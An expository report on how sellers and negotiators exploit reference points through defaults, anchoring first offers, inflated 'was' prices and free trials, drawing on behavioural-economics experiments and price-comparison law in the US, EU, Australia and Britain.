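# How others profit from an agent's reference point by setting defaults, first offers and expectations

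## Reference points and what it means to exploit them

In economics and psychology, a reference point is the outcome against which an agent measures gains and losses. The agent may be a person, a firm or a program that chooses on someone's behalf. A worker who expected a $2,000 bonus and receives $1,500 may feel $500 short, while a colleague who expected nothing and receives the same amount feels $1,500 better off. Experiments since the 1970s have found that choices, as well as feelings, shift with the reference point. Sellers, employers and negotiators often have some influence over the other side's reference point, so they can affect what the other side accepts and may profit from it.

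The status quo is what an agent has, or the state it is in, before it chooses. A default is the option that takes effect if the agent does nothing. The two are often the same, but if a firm enrols all new employees in a pension, a new employee's status quo is having no pension and the default is having one. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) uses "status quo" for both. Either can serve as the agent's reference point.

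Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a lunch companion a coin-flip bet to win $200 or lose $100. The companion declined, saying, "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain." O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) retell the story in *Reference-Dependent Preferences* and work out the arithmetic. Someone who counts losses exactly twice as heavily as gains is indifferent between taking and refusing this bet, or any other even-odds bet whose possible gain is double the possible loss.

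### One trade, seen by an owner and a non-owner

Suppose an agent counts a $10 loss as heavily as a $20 gain and values gaining a coffee mug at $10. Someone offers it a choice between the mug and $15. The agent owns neither, so it compares a $15 gain with a $10 gain and takes the money. Now suppose the agent already owns the mug and the same person offers $15 for it. Giving up the mug is a $10 loss, which weighs as much as a $20 gain, so the agent refuses the $15 and keeps the mug. In both cases the agent could end up with either the mug or $15, and it chose differently only because it started from a different point.

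If the agent is buying the mug and counts the price as a loss, it will pay at most $5, because a $5 loss offsets the $10 gain. The same mug then has a selling price of $20, a cash equivalent of $10 and a buying price of $5. Economists use the term "endowment effect" for the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe an experiment with 77 students at Simon Fraser University. Sellers were given a mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0.25 to $9.25. Choosers had no mug and chose, at each price, between getting a mug and getting the money. Buyers said whether they would buy a mug at each price. The median cut-off price was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Sellers and choosers faced the same two outcomes at every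 price, yet the sellers' median was more than twice the choosers'.

The gap between choosers and buyers, by contrast, was small, and the arithmetic of the example overstates it. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that buyers do not feel the money they spend on a normal purchase as a loss, unless the price seems unusually high. Such a buyer would pay up to about $10 for the mug in the example. Shopkeepers also feel no loss when they hand over goods that they hold for resale. Whether a price seems unusually high depends on the price the buyer has in mind, which a seller can influence.

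A factor of two is close to the average in published research. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. People differ a good deal. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered 1,000 people representative of the US population an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $12, and 60 percent took the bet, compared with 28 percent of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists asked to predict the results guessed about 30 percent for both groups. Across the team's surveys, roughly half of Americans were "loss tolerant", meaning they gave gains more weight than losses.

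Most earlier estimates came from laboratories and students, so the usual figure probably overstates how loss averse an ordinary customer is. However, results from bets for money may not apply to possessions, since someone who enjoys a gamble may still hate to give up something they own, such as a mug. A seller who relies on loss aversion should expect it to influence only some customers.

### What a counterparty can set

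The other party to a deal can set what the agent holds or will get by doing nothing, the first number the agent hears, and what the agent expects.

Car insurance in two American states shows how strongly a default can affect what people choose. New Jersey offered drivers a cheap policy that restricted their right to sue, and let them pay more for the full right. In the first years, 83 percent stayed with the cheap default. Pennsylvania made the full right the default and let drivers switch to a cheaper, restricted policy. Kahneman and colleagues report a study that presented the two schemes to separate groups. Of those who saw the New Jersey version, 23 percent chose to buy the full right to sue, while 53 percent of those who saw the Pennsylvania version kept it. An insurer that earned more on the expensive policy would have good reason to prefer Pennsylvania's default.

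An anchor is a number met early that can similarly draw later estimates or offers towards it. People deciding on a price or quantity often start from an initial value and adjust it, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that they tend to adjust in the right direction but not far enough. Stucke (2011), in *Behavioral Exploitation and Its Implications on Competition and Consumer Protection Policies*, lists the artificially high suggested retail price, from which the customer then bargains down, as a way for firms to exploit consumers. Such a price can both raise the customer's estimate of what the product is worth and become the reference price, so that anything lower feels like a gain.

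Expectations also act as reference points, though they are harder to see than a pre-ticked box or a price tag. A customer who expects to go home with a product feels a loss if they don't get it, and one who expects a low price feels a loss if the price is higher. Economists developed a standard formal model of this in 2006. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, point out that firms selling to such customers have an interest in managing these expectations through sales, advertising or the selection of products on display.

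An agent's reference point can be something the agent can no longer have. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) built a theory of consumer choice around cases where a change of reference point reverses a preference. One question asked people to imagine that a training job was ending and they had to choose between two new jobs. One offered limited contact with others and a 20-minute commute, the other moderately sociable work and a 60-minute commute. When the training job had been isolated and 10 minutes from home, 70 percent chose the job with the shorter commute. When it had been very sociable and 80 minutes away, 33 percent did. The training job affected the choice even though nobody could keep it, because people cared most about whichever feature would be worse than in that job.

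### Why a classical agent does not move

In classical economic theory, an agent ranks its options by their final outcomes and chooses the highest-ranked one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser use this agent as their benchmark and conclude that neither the order of the options nor their labels should affect its choice.

Suppose that such an agent knows everything relevant about the options and can switch between them without effort or expense. If a seller preselects the premium version of a product and the agent prefers the basic one, it changes the selection. If the seller opens the bargaining at $900, the agent learns nothing from the opening price, because it already knows what the product is worth to it. Encouraging the agent to look forward to owning the product doesn't affect its choice either, because it cares about final outcomes, and a disappointed expectation is not one of them. None of these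 moves changes the options or how the agent ranks them. A default can determine which of two equally liked options the agent ends up with, but the agent loses nothing in that case.

Both conditions are needed. If switching takes $5 worth of effort, a seller can keep a rational customer on a default that is up to $5 worse than the best alternative. If the customer is poorly informed, a high opening price may be real evidence of quality, so it makes sense to take it into account.

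An agent can compare outcomes with a reference point and still make the same choices wherever that point is set. O'Donoghue and Sprenger show that if an agent weighs gains and losses equally, in proportion to their size, the reference point subtracts the same constant from every option, so their ranking doesn't change. Loss aversion changes the ranking, and so can diminishing sensitivity, the tendency for each further dollar gained or lost to count for less than the one before.

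Kahneman and Tversky gave a clear example of diminishing sensitivity in 1979. In one problem, people received 1,000 and chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. Most took the certain 500. In the other, people received 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and most took the gamble. In both problems, the choice is between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so a classical agent would choose the same way in both.

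### What counts as exploitation

Moving an agent's reference point does not always hurt the agent. A counterparty exploits an agent when it gains by setting the reference point or the default, and the agent ends up worse off, by its own valuation, than under another plan or setting that was available to it.

Suppose a firm mails the mug to the agent from the earlier example, with a $15 bill that the agent must pay unless it returns the mug. The agent would have paid at most $10 in a shop. Once it has the mug, though, returning it is a loss that weighs as much as a $20 gain, so it pays the bill, assuming it treats the $15 as ordinary spending. The firm has sold the agent for $15 something the agent had valued at $10 the day before the parcel came.

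The firm might reply that the agent, who now owns the mug, would not sell it for less than $20 and so got a bargain. An experiment by Loewenstein and Kahneman gives some reason to doubt this. They gave pens to half of a class of 63 students and a token for an unspecified gift to the rest. Later, 56 percent of the pen owners but only 24 percent of the others preferred a pen to two chocolate bars. Yet when the students rated a list of possible gifts, the owners did not rate pens as more attractive than the others did. Ownership seems to have made giving up the pen more painful without making the pen more enjoyable. That pain is real while it lasts, so the experiment does not settle whether the agent got a bargain. But there is good reason to use the agent's valuation from before the parcel arrived, because the firm could influence a later one and so shape the standard by which its own conduct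 is judged.

Heidhues and Kőszegi take the same standpoint when they review models of pricing to loss-averse buyers. In some of these models, the seller leads a buyer into a purchase that, by her own calculation in advance, leaves her worse off than staying out of the market. The buyer is fully rational and makes no mistake about the price or the product. She agrees to buy if a bargain turns up, that prospect makes her expect to own the product, and she then pays the full price rather than go without. They distinguish these cases from those in which customers overlook part of the price. Both kinds of customer can end up worse off, but reading the contract more carefully would have helped only the one who overlooked a charge.

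Firms also respond to loss aversion in ways that suit the customer. Many people dislike bills that vary from month to month, and a seller may profit by offering them the flat fee they already prefer.

Someone can exploit a reference point without lying. A lie gives the agent a false belief, whereas the firm with the mug stated its terms truthfully. The two methods can overlap, as when a shop invents a former price. Exploitation also differs from ordinary persuasion, which gives the agent information or reasons that bear on what the thing is worth. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate conveys the same information as one who cites a 10 percent fatality rate, yet some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree after hearing the first wording.

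Philosophers discuss such influence as manipulation, which *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) places among rational persuasion, deception and coercion. They have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts by whether they stress bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. Exploitation, as this report uses the term, depends on the result, so it can happen openly, as with a clearly labelled default. Someone can also manipulate a person for that person's own good.

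That last possibility is central to the debate over nudges, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's name for gentle influences meant to improve people's choices. An employer who enrols staff in a pension that they would choose on reflection is not exploiting them, because this does not leave them worse off. Defenders of nudges often add that someone has to pick a default anyway. That is true, but it does not justify picking the default that costs customers most. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, some jostling is inevitable on a crowded subway car, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

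### Other reasons for keeping the status quo

Many agents stick with the status quo for reasons that have little to do with loss aversion. Samuelson and Zeckhauser list the costs of switching and of finding and analysing alternatives, the wish to justify past investments, and the fear of regret, which tends to be stronger when a bad outcome comes from acting than when the same outcome comes from doing nothing. In their experiments, people favoured the status quo even when switching was free and the question mentioned no gains or losses, as in a choice of car colour, so they concluded that loss aversion could not be the only cause. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with two groups of just over 300 Americans each, found strong support for the bias in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

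The reason an agent stays put determines what will protect it. A shorter cancellation form helps a customer deterred by the effort, while a reminder or a page that requires an active choice helps one who was not paying attention. For people daunted by comparing their options, Samuelson and Zeckhauser proposed that a pension fund show members their projected savings under several allocations without marking which one they currently hold.

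Loss aversion is harder to counter. Someone who knows that ownership will change their view can set a maximum price before taking a product home, but a warning alone may do little. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained the bias to their subjects afterwards, most accepted that it existed but were slightly sceptical that they would fall for it themselves. An agent with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, may keep what it has because it does not strictly prefer anything else. In that case, an easier form or a timely reminder gives it no reason to switch.

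## First offers and fictitious reference prices, from 1974

An anchor is the easiest reference point to set, since it takes only a spoken or printed number. Psychologists first studied anchors as a source of error in estimates. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among subjects who were given 10 and 45 percent among those who were given 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

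In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had students and working estate agents tour a house in Arizona. They gave everyone the same packet of information and varied only the list price, from $65,900 to $83,900. Agents who saw the lowest list price valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw the highest valued it at about $75,200. That gap of about $7,400 was 41 percent of the $18,000 difference in list price. The figure for students was 48 percent. In a later test, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, the figure for agents was 67 percent. Unlike a number from a wheel, a list price is some evidence of what a house is worth, so the agents were not necessarily wrong to give it weight.

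### First offers in negotiations

In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) ran three experiments in which pairs of people negotiated a price as buyer and seller. Whichever side made the first offer got the better outcome, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price.

Later studies mostly found the same. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, pooled 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who moved first did better by 0.42 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Ambitious first offers beat moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations, a very large effect.

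However, ambitious offers also led to fewer deals and left their recipients less satisfied. Many studies leave failed negotiations out of their results, which makes an ambitious opening look better than it is. Suppose a seller would rather keep a bicycle than take less than $500 for it. A moderate opening leads to a sale at $600 nine times in ten, and an ambitious one to a sale at $650 six times in ten. The seller's average gain over $500 is $90 either way.

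Moving first can also backfire if the seller knows too little. A seller who asks $500 when the buyer was about to offer $600 has anchored the negotiation too low. Petrowsky and colleagues found that first offers mattered less as negotiations became more complex, for example when the parties had to settle several issues besides price.

### Whether anchors change what people will pay

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argued in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that anchors can change what people think goods are worth, so a first offer may affect more than the bargaining. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Some of the purchases were real, and the rules gave the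 students no reason to misstate their maximum. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay up to $56 on average for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest would pay up to $16.

The students still agreed on which products were better. For example, more than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people often start without a definite value for a product, settle on one influenced by whatever number is at hand, and then keep later valuations consistent with it. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an average wine will value a rare one at more than $25. If this is right, a seller who gets a customer to accept one high price may also benefit on later sales.

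In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others considered 50 cents, and the rest saw no price. They all then named the payment they would require for further noises. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, even though both groups knew from listening what they were pricing.

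Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result for ordinary products. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) had students at the University of California, Los Angeles generate a random number on a computer and then price similar goods. Among 79 students who named selling prices, the correlations between the random number and the price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. Among 78 who named buying prices, the correlations were all close to zero. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested lotteries and found no anchoring.

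In a larger experiment in Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a die to produce an anchor for the price of a bottle of wine. Those with above-median anchors asked for €6.07 on average to give up the bottle, and those with below-median anchors asked for €5.79, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People who roll a die know that the number means nothing. In one earlier study that used social security numbers, which should be equally meaningless, about a third of the participants said they had thought the number was informative.

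*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results of all kinds, found a large average difference between high and low anchors, 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after corrections for unpublished studies. But the effect was smaller or absent for random numbers and for numbers that people happened to see. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reaches the same conclusion about unrelated numbers in the background. Brzozowicz's *The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks* tested several anchors for a cosmetic product, and only the real price of a similar product affected what people said they would pay.

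To raise a customer's willingness to pay, a seller's number therefore probably has to seem relevant to the product's value, as a list price or a former price does.

### Explanations and defences

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. Suppose a buyer thinks a used car is worth between $6,000 and $8,000, and the seller asks for $10,000. The buyer adjusts downwards and stops at $8,000, the first plausible figure. If this explanation is right, thinking harder should help, and so should writing down an estimate before hearing the asking price. The evidence on effort is mixed, since payments for accuracy made no difference in 1974, but incentives were associated with smaller effects in the meta-analysis.

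Another explanation is selective recall. HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* gives the example of a high list price that draws real estate agents' attention to a house's spacious rooms and new roof and away from its small yard and old furnace. Deliberately thinking about facts that point the other way should counter this. Galinsky and Mussweiler tested the idea by asking the negotiator who moved second to think about the opponent's alternatives to a deal, the worst price the opponent would accept, or their own target price. Each removed the advantage of moving first.

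Petrowsky and colleagues ran two further experiments with 2,121 participants to compare eight possible mechanisms. Selective recall accounted for the effect of first offers on counteroffers, while anger accounted for the failed deals.

People may also treat the offer as information, taking a high asking price as a sign that the product is good or that the seller has other buyers and can wait. This explains why dice have so little effect on valuations, but not why the wheel of fortune influenced people who watched it spin. A buyer influenced in this way should ask where the number came from and look for better evidence, such as recent prices for similar goods. Thinking about the opponent's limits would also help, because they are better evidence of the likely price than an opening offer is.

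### The pleasure of a bargain

A "was" price can make a purchase attractive as a deal, besides suggesting what the product is worth. In 1985, the economist Richard Thaler called this appeal transaction utility and separated it from acquisition utility, the value of the goods minus the price. Thaler asked people to imagine lying on a beach while a friend went to buy them a beer. The median price they would pay was $2.65 if the beer came from a fancy hotel and $1.50 if it came from a run-down grocery store, although they would drink the same beer on the same beach. They expected a hotel to charge more, so a higher price seemed fair.

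A simplified version of Thaler's formula is

U = (v − p) + t(r − p),

where v is what the goods are worth to the buyer, p is the price, r is the reference price and t is the weight the buyer gives to getting a good deal. The customer buys if U is positive.

For example, a shop might price a coat at $60 and mark it "was $100". A customer who values the coat at $55 and has a t of 0.25 gets an acquisition utility of −$5 and a transaction utility of $10, which is a quarter of the $40 saving. The total is $5, so the customer buys the coat. If the tag had shown only the $60 price and the customer had thought that normal, the total would have been −$5 and the shop would have lost the sale. With the "was" price, the shop could charge up to $64. As long as the customer believes the "was" price, each extra dollar on it raises that limit by 20 cents.

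Now suppose the shop never sold the coat at $100. The customer's enjoyment of the bargain, which the shop's defenders could say was worth more than the $5 overpayment, then depends on a false belief. If the customer learns that the shop normally charges $50, the saving turns into a $10 overcharge, which a loss-averse customer who counts losses double will feel as another −$5. The total is then −$10, so by their own valuation the customer would have been better off not buying the coat.

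### When a former price is honest evidence

A rational customer who takes no pleasure in bargains may also care about a past price. In *Discount Pricing* (2020), Mark Armstrong and Yongmin Chen show how a high initial price can indicate that the seller chose to supply a good product. They reason that some early customers can judge quality for themselves, so a seller of poor goods could not have sold much at a high price.

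For example, suppose half of all jackets are well made and half are poor. Early customers are keen, know about clothes and will pay $100 for a good jacket. Later customers can't tell good jackets from poor ones. A good jacket is worth $60 to them and a poor one $20, so without more information they will pay at most $40. If they can trust a "was $100" label, they will pay $60, and the seller of good jackets earns $20 more on each one. This gives sellers a reason to stock good jackets.

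The seller of poor jackets can print the same label. If customers know that any seller can do this without consequences, they ignore the label and go back to paying $40, even for good jackets. The lie then earns nothing, and honest sellers have lost a way to show that their jackets are good.

A false label pays when enough customers believe it. A seller with poor jackets already in stock can charge $40 and sell to everyone, or use a false label, charge $60 and sell only to believers. The lie is more profitable if over two-thirds of customers believe it. If the seller expects fines and lost reputation to cost $5 per customer, including those who don't buy, the threshold rises to three-quarters. Enforcement makes lying more expensive, but it also makes customers more trusting, so the remaining lies work better.

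Armstrong and Chen also consider clearance sales. Customers should suspect that something is wrong with a product that failed to sell at a low price, whereas one that failed to sell at a high price may only have been too expensive.

Inflated list prices sometimes achieve little in practice. An analysis of more than 14,000 American home sales found that higher starting prices went with higher selling prices, after adjusting for the homes' features, their locations and the timing of the sales. But overpricing the average home by 10 to 20 percent added only $117 to $163 to the sale price. That is far less than the experiments with estate agents suggest, perhaps because home buyers compare many properties and take their time. A shopper choosing biscuits has less reason to check, and retailers have kept using doubtful "was" prices despite the legal risk.

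### The law on price comparisons

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing*, from 1964, set out how the Commission interprets the general ban on deceptive practices. Under the guides, a retailer may advertise a former price if it openly offered the goods at that price, in good faith, for a reasonably substantial period in the recent course of business, even if it sold none. The guides do not specify how many days count as substantial. In their example of deceptive pricing, a retailer who normally sells a pen for $7.50 raises the price to $10 for a few days, expecting to sell hardly any, and then advertises a cut from $10 to $7.50.

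Since 2022, a trader in the European Union that announces a price reduction must refer to the lowest price it charged in at least the 30 days before. The discount supermarket Aldi Süd tried to comply by printing that price in its brochures, but it calculated the discount from the price it had charged just before the offer. One brochure offered bananas at €1.29, down from €1.69, which Euronews (2024) reported as an advertised cut of 23 percent. But Aldi had also charged €1.29 within the previous 30 days. The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-330/23* (2024) requires traders to calculate the reduction from the 30-day low, so the reduction on the bananas was zero. The same rule applies to slogans that present a price as especially good, such as Aldi's "price highlight".

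Australian law has no such formula in its general ban on misleading claims, so the regulator had to argue its case against the two largest supermarkets in court. *Woolworths misled shoppers. Hundreds of millions in fines could be next* (Fels, 2026) describes the judgment of 4 December 2026 against Woolworths. The court examined 12 products, including biscuits, laundry powder and baby food. Woolworths had raised the price of each, typically for only three to four weeks, and then advertised it under the slogan "Prices Dropped". Earlier that year, the same judge had ruled that some of the "Down Down" discounts at its rival Coles were not genuine. The court will decide the penalties in 2027.

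Dynamic Business' *How SMEs can fix discount signage and clearance pricing* reports that the court has in effect set a 12-week rule for "was" prices. That would be much stricter than the EU's 30-day rule. The EU rule would usually have caught the Woolworths discounts too, because the higher prices lasted three to four weeks, which leaves the old price inside the 30-day window. But a retailer able to keep its price high for five weeks could get around the EU rule.

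Smaller cases bring smaller penalties. *ACCC fines digiDirect $99,000 over misleading strikethrough discounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Australian electronics retailer showed a $149 keyboard next to a crossed-out price of $229, which customers had rarely paid. A penalty of A$99,000 may not deter a large retailer that expects the label to bring in more. In November 2026, the ACCC began another check of Black Friday promotions. *ACCC targets Black Friday emails, socials* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the regulator is looking for reference prices at which retailers never sold the product, or had not done so recently, and that it is checking emails and social media for the first time, as well as websites.

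In Britain, a parliamentary committee wants an explicit ban on misleading discounts before Black Friday 2027. Business Quarter's *MPs call for fake discount ban* (2026) reports that the committee's proposals also cover recommended retail prices that bear little relation to what customers ordinarily pay. A 30-day rule based on the trader's own prices would not cover these, because the trader may never have charged the recommended price.

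## Free trials, return policies and the endowment effect, from 1980

A shop can also shift a customer's reference point by letting them take the product home. Richard Thaler described this method in 1980 in "Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice", the article that named the endowment effect. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), which awarded Thaler the Nobel prize, credits the article with first laying out his plan to bring psychology into economics.

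One of Thaler's examples was a wine collector, the economist Richard Rosett. In an article for Chicago Booth, Thaler writes that Rosett had paid as little as $5 for bottles he could sell for $100. He drank them on special occasions but never sold one, and he refused to pay more than $30 for any bottle. His choices implied that the same wine was worth both more and less than $100 to him.

Thaler applied the endowment effect to the two-week trial with a money-back guarantee. In the shop, the customer decides whether to take the product home, and seems to risk only the trouble of carrying it there and back. Two weeks later, they decide whether to keep it, and returning it may feel like a loss, as with the mug that came in the mail with a $15 bill.

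### The mug experiments

In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave 76 students a coffee mug each, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered to swap the mug for a large Swiss chocolate bar. Only 11 percent accepted. Another 87 students started with the chocolate, and 10 percent swapped it for a mug. Of 55 others who started with neither and chose between the two, 56 percent took the mug. If ownership made no difference, about 44 percent of the mug owners and 56 percent of the chocolate owners should have traded.

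Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested whether the effect would survive in a market where people could learn. First, 44 Cornell students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a different sum for each student. The experimenters then gave every other student a mug that cost $6 at the bookstore. Owners said whether they would sell at each of a list of prices, and the others said whether they would buy. The students did this four times, knowing that one randomly chosen round would count, and then did a similar series with pens. Because mugs were assigned by seat, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each round.

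| Market | Trades expected | Trades made | Median buying price | Median selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, three rounds | 33 | 33 | Same as selling price | Same as buying price |
| Mugs, four rounds | 44 | 9 | $2.25–$2.75 | $5.25 |
| Pens, four rounds | 44 | 18 | $0.75 | $1.75–$2.50 |
| Mugs, one round at a random price | 14.5 | 6 | $2.25 | $5.75 |

Participants traded the tokens under the same rules as the mugs, so neither the effort of trading nor confusion about the forms could easily explain why so few mugs changed hands. The last row comes from a separate experiment with 59 students at Simon Fraser University. Some economists had suspected that students misstated their valuations to influence the market price, so the experimenters drew the price at random, and the gap remained.

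Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people did not learn to ignore ownership over successive rounds, but one of their experiments supports this less well. In a mug market with about 74 students, the median selling price fell from 3.8 times the median buying price in the first round to 1.8 times in the fourth and fifth.

### How a trial wins extra sales

Suppose a product is worth v to a customer who does not own it, its price is p, and the customer counts losses λ times as heavily as gains. In a shop, a customer who treats the price as ordinary spending buys if v is greater than p. Once the product feels like theirs, returning it means a loss of λv in exchange for a refund of p, so they keep it if

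λv > p.

A customer whose v lies between p/λ and p would refuse the product in the shop but keep it after a trial.

For example, a shop buys headphones for $60 a pair and sells them for $100. Of its 100 customers, 20 value a pair at $120, 40 at $80 and 40 at $40. In the store, it sells 20 pairs and earns $800. Suppose it instead lets all 100 customers try a pair at home. If λ is 1.5, the $80 customers would give up their headphones only for at least $120, so they keep them. The $40 customers would accept $60, so they return theirs for the $100 refund. The shop makes $40 on each of 60 sales, or $2,400. If each of the 40 returns costs it $25 in postage, inspection and lost resale value, its profit is $1,400.

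Cutting the price to $80 would also have sold 60 pairs, for a profit of $1,200, so the trial is better for the shop only if a return costs less than $30. The middle group of customers would be better off with the price cut, because under the trial they each pay $100 for headphones they valued at $80 beforehand, a total overpayment of $800.

The timing of the payment can matter too. If customers pay at the end of the trial and count the payment as a loss, it weighs λp. They then keep the headphones only if λv > λp, that is, if v > p, so customers who value them at $80 send them back. A shop avoids this problem by taking the money first and promising a refund.

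Customers may accept a free trial because they don't foresee how attached they will become to the product. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler found in 1995 that people who imagined owning a mug predicted a lower selling price than they asked for once they had it.

### Touch, time and lenient returns

Customers may start to feel like owners before they own a product. In 2009 experiments by Joann Peck and Suzanne Shu, people who could handle an object felt more ownership of it than people who could only look, and they valued it more unless it was unpleasant to touch. The information people get from touch is a less likely explanation, because in a 2008 experiment by James Wolf, Hal Arkes and Waleed Muhanna, people who held a mug for 30 seconds before an auction bid more than those who held it for 10, and the extra 20 seconds can't have taught them much about it. Jochen Reb and Terry Connolly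 separated possession from legal ownership, and found that people valued an object more when they had it in hand, while being told that they owned it had little effect. This helps sellers who offer trials, because the customer has the product before the sale is final.

In a field experiment, Hema Yoganarasimhan, Ebrahim Barzegary and Abhishek Pani randomly assigned new software users to free trials of 7, 14 or 30 days. The 7-day trial produced about 6 percent more subscriptions than the 30-day one. Michal Strahilevitz and George Loewenstein had found in 1998 that people valued an object more the longer they had owned it, which suggests that longer trials should sell more. People may grow less attached to software than to a physical object, or a month of free use may cover all the work they needed it for. If users did grow more attached over time, the effect was too weak to make up for the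 drawbacks of a long trial.

The evidence on returns is more favourable to sellers. Narayan Janakiraman, Holly Syrdal and Ryan Freling found in a 2016 meta-analysis that lenient policies increased purchases more than they increased returns. Full refunds and easy procedures raised purchases, while longer return periods were associated with fewer returns. Customers growing attached to the product would explain this last result, but so would customers putting off the return and then forgetting about it.

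### Learning, reassurance and forgetting

A trial can raise sales even if customers weigh losses and gains equally. Suppose a pair of shoes costs $100 and has an even chance of fitting a customer, who values them at $140 if they fit and $40 if they don't. They are worth $90 on average, so the customer won't buy them without trying them on. With free returns, the customer orders them, and half the time they fit, so the shop makes a sale and the customer gains $40. Eric Anderson, Karsten Hansen and Duncan Simester estimated from a clothing retailer's data that the option to return women's shoes was worth more than $15 per purchase to customers and raised purchases by more than half.

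Sellers often refund more than a returned product is worth to them. Matthews and Persico (2005), in *Information Acquisition and the Excess Refund Puzzle*, explain this without relying on the endowment effect, in which customers become attached to what they own. In their model, customers can learn what a product is worth to them by investigating before they buy or by buying it and trying it. A generous refund discourages them from investigating first, which leads to an inefficiently high number of returns.

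Offering a trial can also reassure customers about quality, since a seller of poor goods would get many of them back. Schmidbauer (2019), in *Free product trials*, models a seller who knows the quality of a product that will suit some customers better than others. Only sellers whose product is above a certain quality offer a trial, and fewer do when personal fit matters more, because a trial also shows some customers that the product doesn't suit them. A law that made trials mandatory would benefit customers and cost sellers money, and the combined effect is unclear. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection*, similarly find that generous return terms make a salesperson's advice credible to rational customers. The American Economic Association describes laboratory games by James Andreoni in which enforced satisfaction guarantees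 greatly increased trust between buyers and sellers.

Some customers keep a product because they forget to return it or cancel. Taubinsky includes free-trial offers in a model of people who don't always pay attention to a choice they have yet to make. In a firm's sales figures, forgetful customers look the same as those who have become attached to the product. The two groups are hardest to tell apart when a trial renews automatically as a paid subscription, because doing nothing then counts as buying.

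Laws on cooling-off periods rely on customers to undo a purchase. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) describes American laws that give customers three days to cancel certain contracts. Sovern told Marketplace that few people seem to use this right (*Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, 2024). That could mean the right is useless, or that sellers offer better deals because customers could cancel. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* favours the first reading. Customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they considered the alternative better, and about 30 percent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. A rule that cancels any sale the customer does not confirm would probably protect more people, whether attachment or inertia keeps them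 from cancelling.

### Experiments in which the gap disappeared

By the early 2000s, researchers had found selling prices well above buying prices for many kinds of goods, and *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* notes that the gap was much larger than economists expected. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that the experiments might be causing the gap. People are used to asking for more than they would accept and offering less than they would pay, and they may do so even when the rules make it in their interest to state their true values. When Plott and Zeiler trained their subjects in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice rounds and kept their answers anonymous, the gap for mugs disappeared.

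Isoni, Loomes and Sugden, in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, repeated the experiment and again found no gap for mugs. But they found a large and lasting gap for lotteries under the same procedures, as had Plott and Zeiler in data they left out of their 2005 article. If misunderstanding were the whole explanation, training should have removed both gaps. Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment effect theory, subject misconceptions and enhancement effect theory*, replied that experimenters can turn the gap for ordinary goods on and off by changing the procedure. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, could not eliminate the gap, even for mugs. Another experiment reproduced the original result with and without anonymity, which suggests that training was the important part of the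 procedure.

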